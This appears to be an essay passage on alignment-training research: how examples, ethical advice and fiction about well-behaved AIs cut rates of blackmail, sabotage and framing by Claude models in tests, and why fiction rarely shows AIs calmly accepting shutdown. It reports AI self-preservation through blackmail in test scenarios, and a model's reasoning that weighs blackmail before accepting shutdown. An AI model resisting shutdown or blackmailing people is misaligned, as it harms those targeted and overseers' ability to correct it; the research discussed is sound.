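Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of extra training. The first three rows of the table show averages for Claude Sonnet 4 across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The last row comes from a separate experiment on blackmail alone, so its figures aren't comparable with the others.

| Extra training | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | Fell from 22% to 15% |
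| The same, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | Fell from 22% to about 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | Fell from 22% to about 1% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, plus stories | Fell from 65% to 19% |

The result in the first row is surprisingly poor. All of the roughly 10,000 examples showed an AI declining to do something very similar to what the tests tempted the model to do, but the model mostly failed to do the same. It did much better when the examples explained why the AI had declined.

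Examples of Claude giving advice worked best and took about a tenth as much text, even though the user has the dilemma in those examples and Claude only has to help think it through. The quality of the advice was crucial. In the final step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

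The advice also helped on a broader set of tests. That matters more than the blackmail figure, because an AI can learn not to blackmail people without becoming much more trustworthy. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the blackmail tests, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from that training.

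Kutasov and colleagues directly tested whether fiction changes a model's behavior. They took a model straight from pre-training and trained it on 14 million tokens of plainly fictional stories about AIs that act as Claude's constitution recommends. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. After some ordinary conversational training, the model misbehaved significantly less than one that hadn't been trained on the stories. So stories alone can change what a model does in situations quite different from the ones they describe.

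In another experiment they added about 12,000 stories to a mixture of other documents. In these stories, an AI with good "mental health" sets sensible boundaries, doesn't dwell on its mistakes and stays calm in difficult conversations. The narrator often describes the AI's thoughts and feelings. Adding the stories reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

Two differences may explain why fiction worked here after doing so little for Tice and colleagues. The Claude models are far more capable, and so probably better at applying a story's lesson elsewhere. Anthropic's stories also spell out the AI's reasons, and adding reasons made the examples in the first row of the table effective. Huckleberry Finn's steadfast companion may have been good without ever explaining why.

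A model trained on documents about the constitution still doesn't seem to fully absorb them. It gives somewhat different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself, a gap Kutasov and colleagues found even in Claude Opus 4.5. They also warn that good stories won't stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating.

### Humanlike and alien role models

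Tice and colleagues sorted their documents by whether the AI behaved well, not by whether its motives were humanlike. They would have classed a document as showing bad behavior whether its AI seized power out of resentment or to count more sand. We therefore can't tell from their main results whether AM or a paperclip maker is the worse influence.

Kutasov and colleagues made their characters humanlike on purpose. They reasoned that a model's knowledge of characters comes largely from human psychology, so an AI with the habits of a well-adjusted person should also share such people's other good behavior. This is a sensible bet, but they didn't compare these stories with stories about a well-behaved AI with an alien mind. They say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

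A fairer comparison would keep the good behaviour the same and change the motive. In one set of stories, an AI might refuse to blackmail Kyle because it feels sorry for him. In another, it might feel nothing for Kyle but refuse because it doesn't care whether it continues to exist. If the persona selection model is right, training on the first set should improve behaviour in more situations, because models have already learned a lot about how compassionate people behave. But it might also give the model traits that compassionate people have and developers don't want, such as a dread of death.

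### An AI that doesn't mind being switched off

Developers would like an AI to be at ease with being switched off, but this trait is probably rare in fiction. If Hermann is right that writers design their AIs for drama, they have little use for one that hands over its work and lets somebody turn it off, because nobody in the scene would be in danger.

When a fictional AI does accept its end, the author usually treats it as a momentous event. HAL helps the second crew escape, knowing that his own ship won't survive. The Mind in *Look to Windward* chooses death after eight centuries of grief. A model trained on these scenes would learn that being switched off is a tragedy that a noble character can bear. Golem's promise not to defend itself is closer to what developers want, though few of them would want the rest of its personality.

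Human characters don't fill the gap well, because nobody can pause a person overnight, restore her from a copy or run a thousand of her at once. Literature therefore rarely covers these situations, though it covers death extensively. A model that draws on human feelings about death is using the closest comparison it has, but those feelings may be badly wrong for a system that can stop and start again without harm.

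Some human experience does fit, however. Kutasov and colleagues quote the reasoning of a model that faced Kyle after it was trained on advice. The model considers blackmail, gossip, a complaint to management and several other options, then decides to comply. It reasons that the company has followed a proper process and that new leaders are entitled to new priorities. It adds that an AI that would blackmail people to survive is "exactly the kind of AI that *should* be shut down".

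It sounds more like a civil servant after an election than a hero facing death. Civil servants, retiring judges and outgoing captains often hand over to people they disagree with, and plenty of writing explains how to do it well. Novelists have seldom given that role to a computer.
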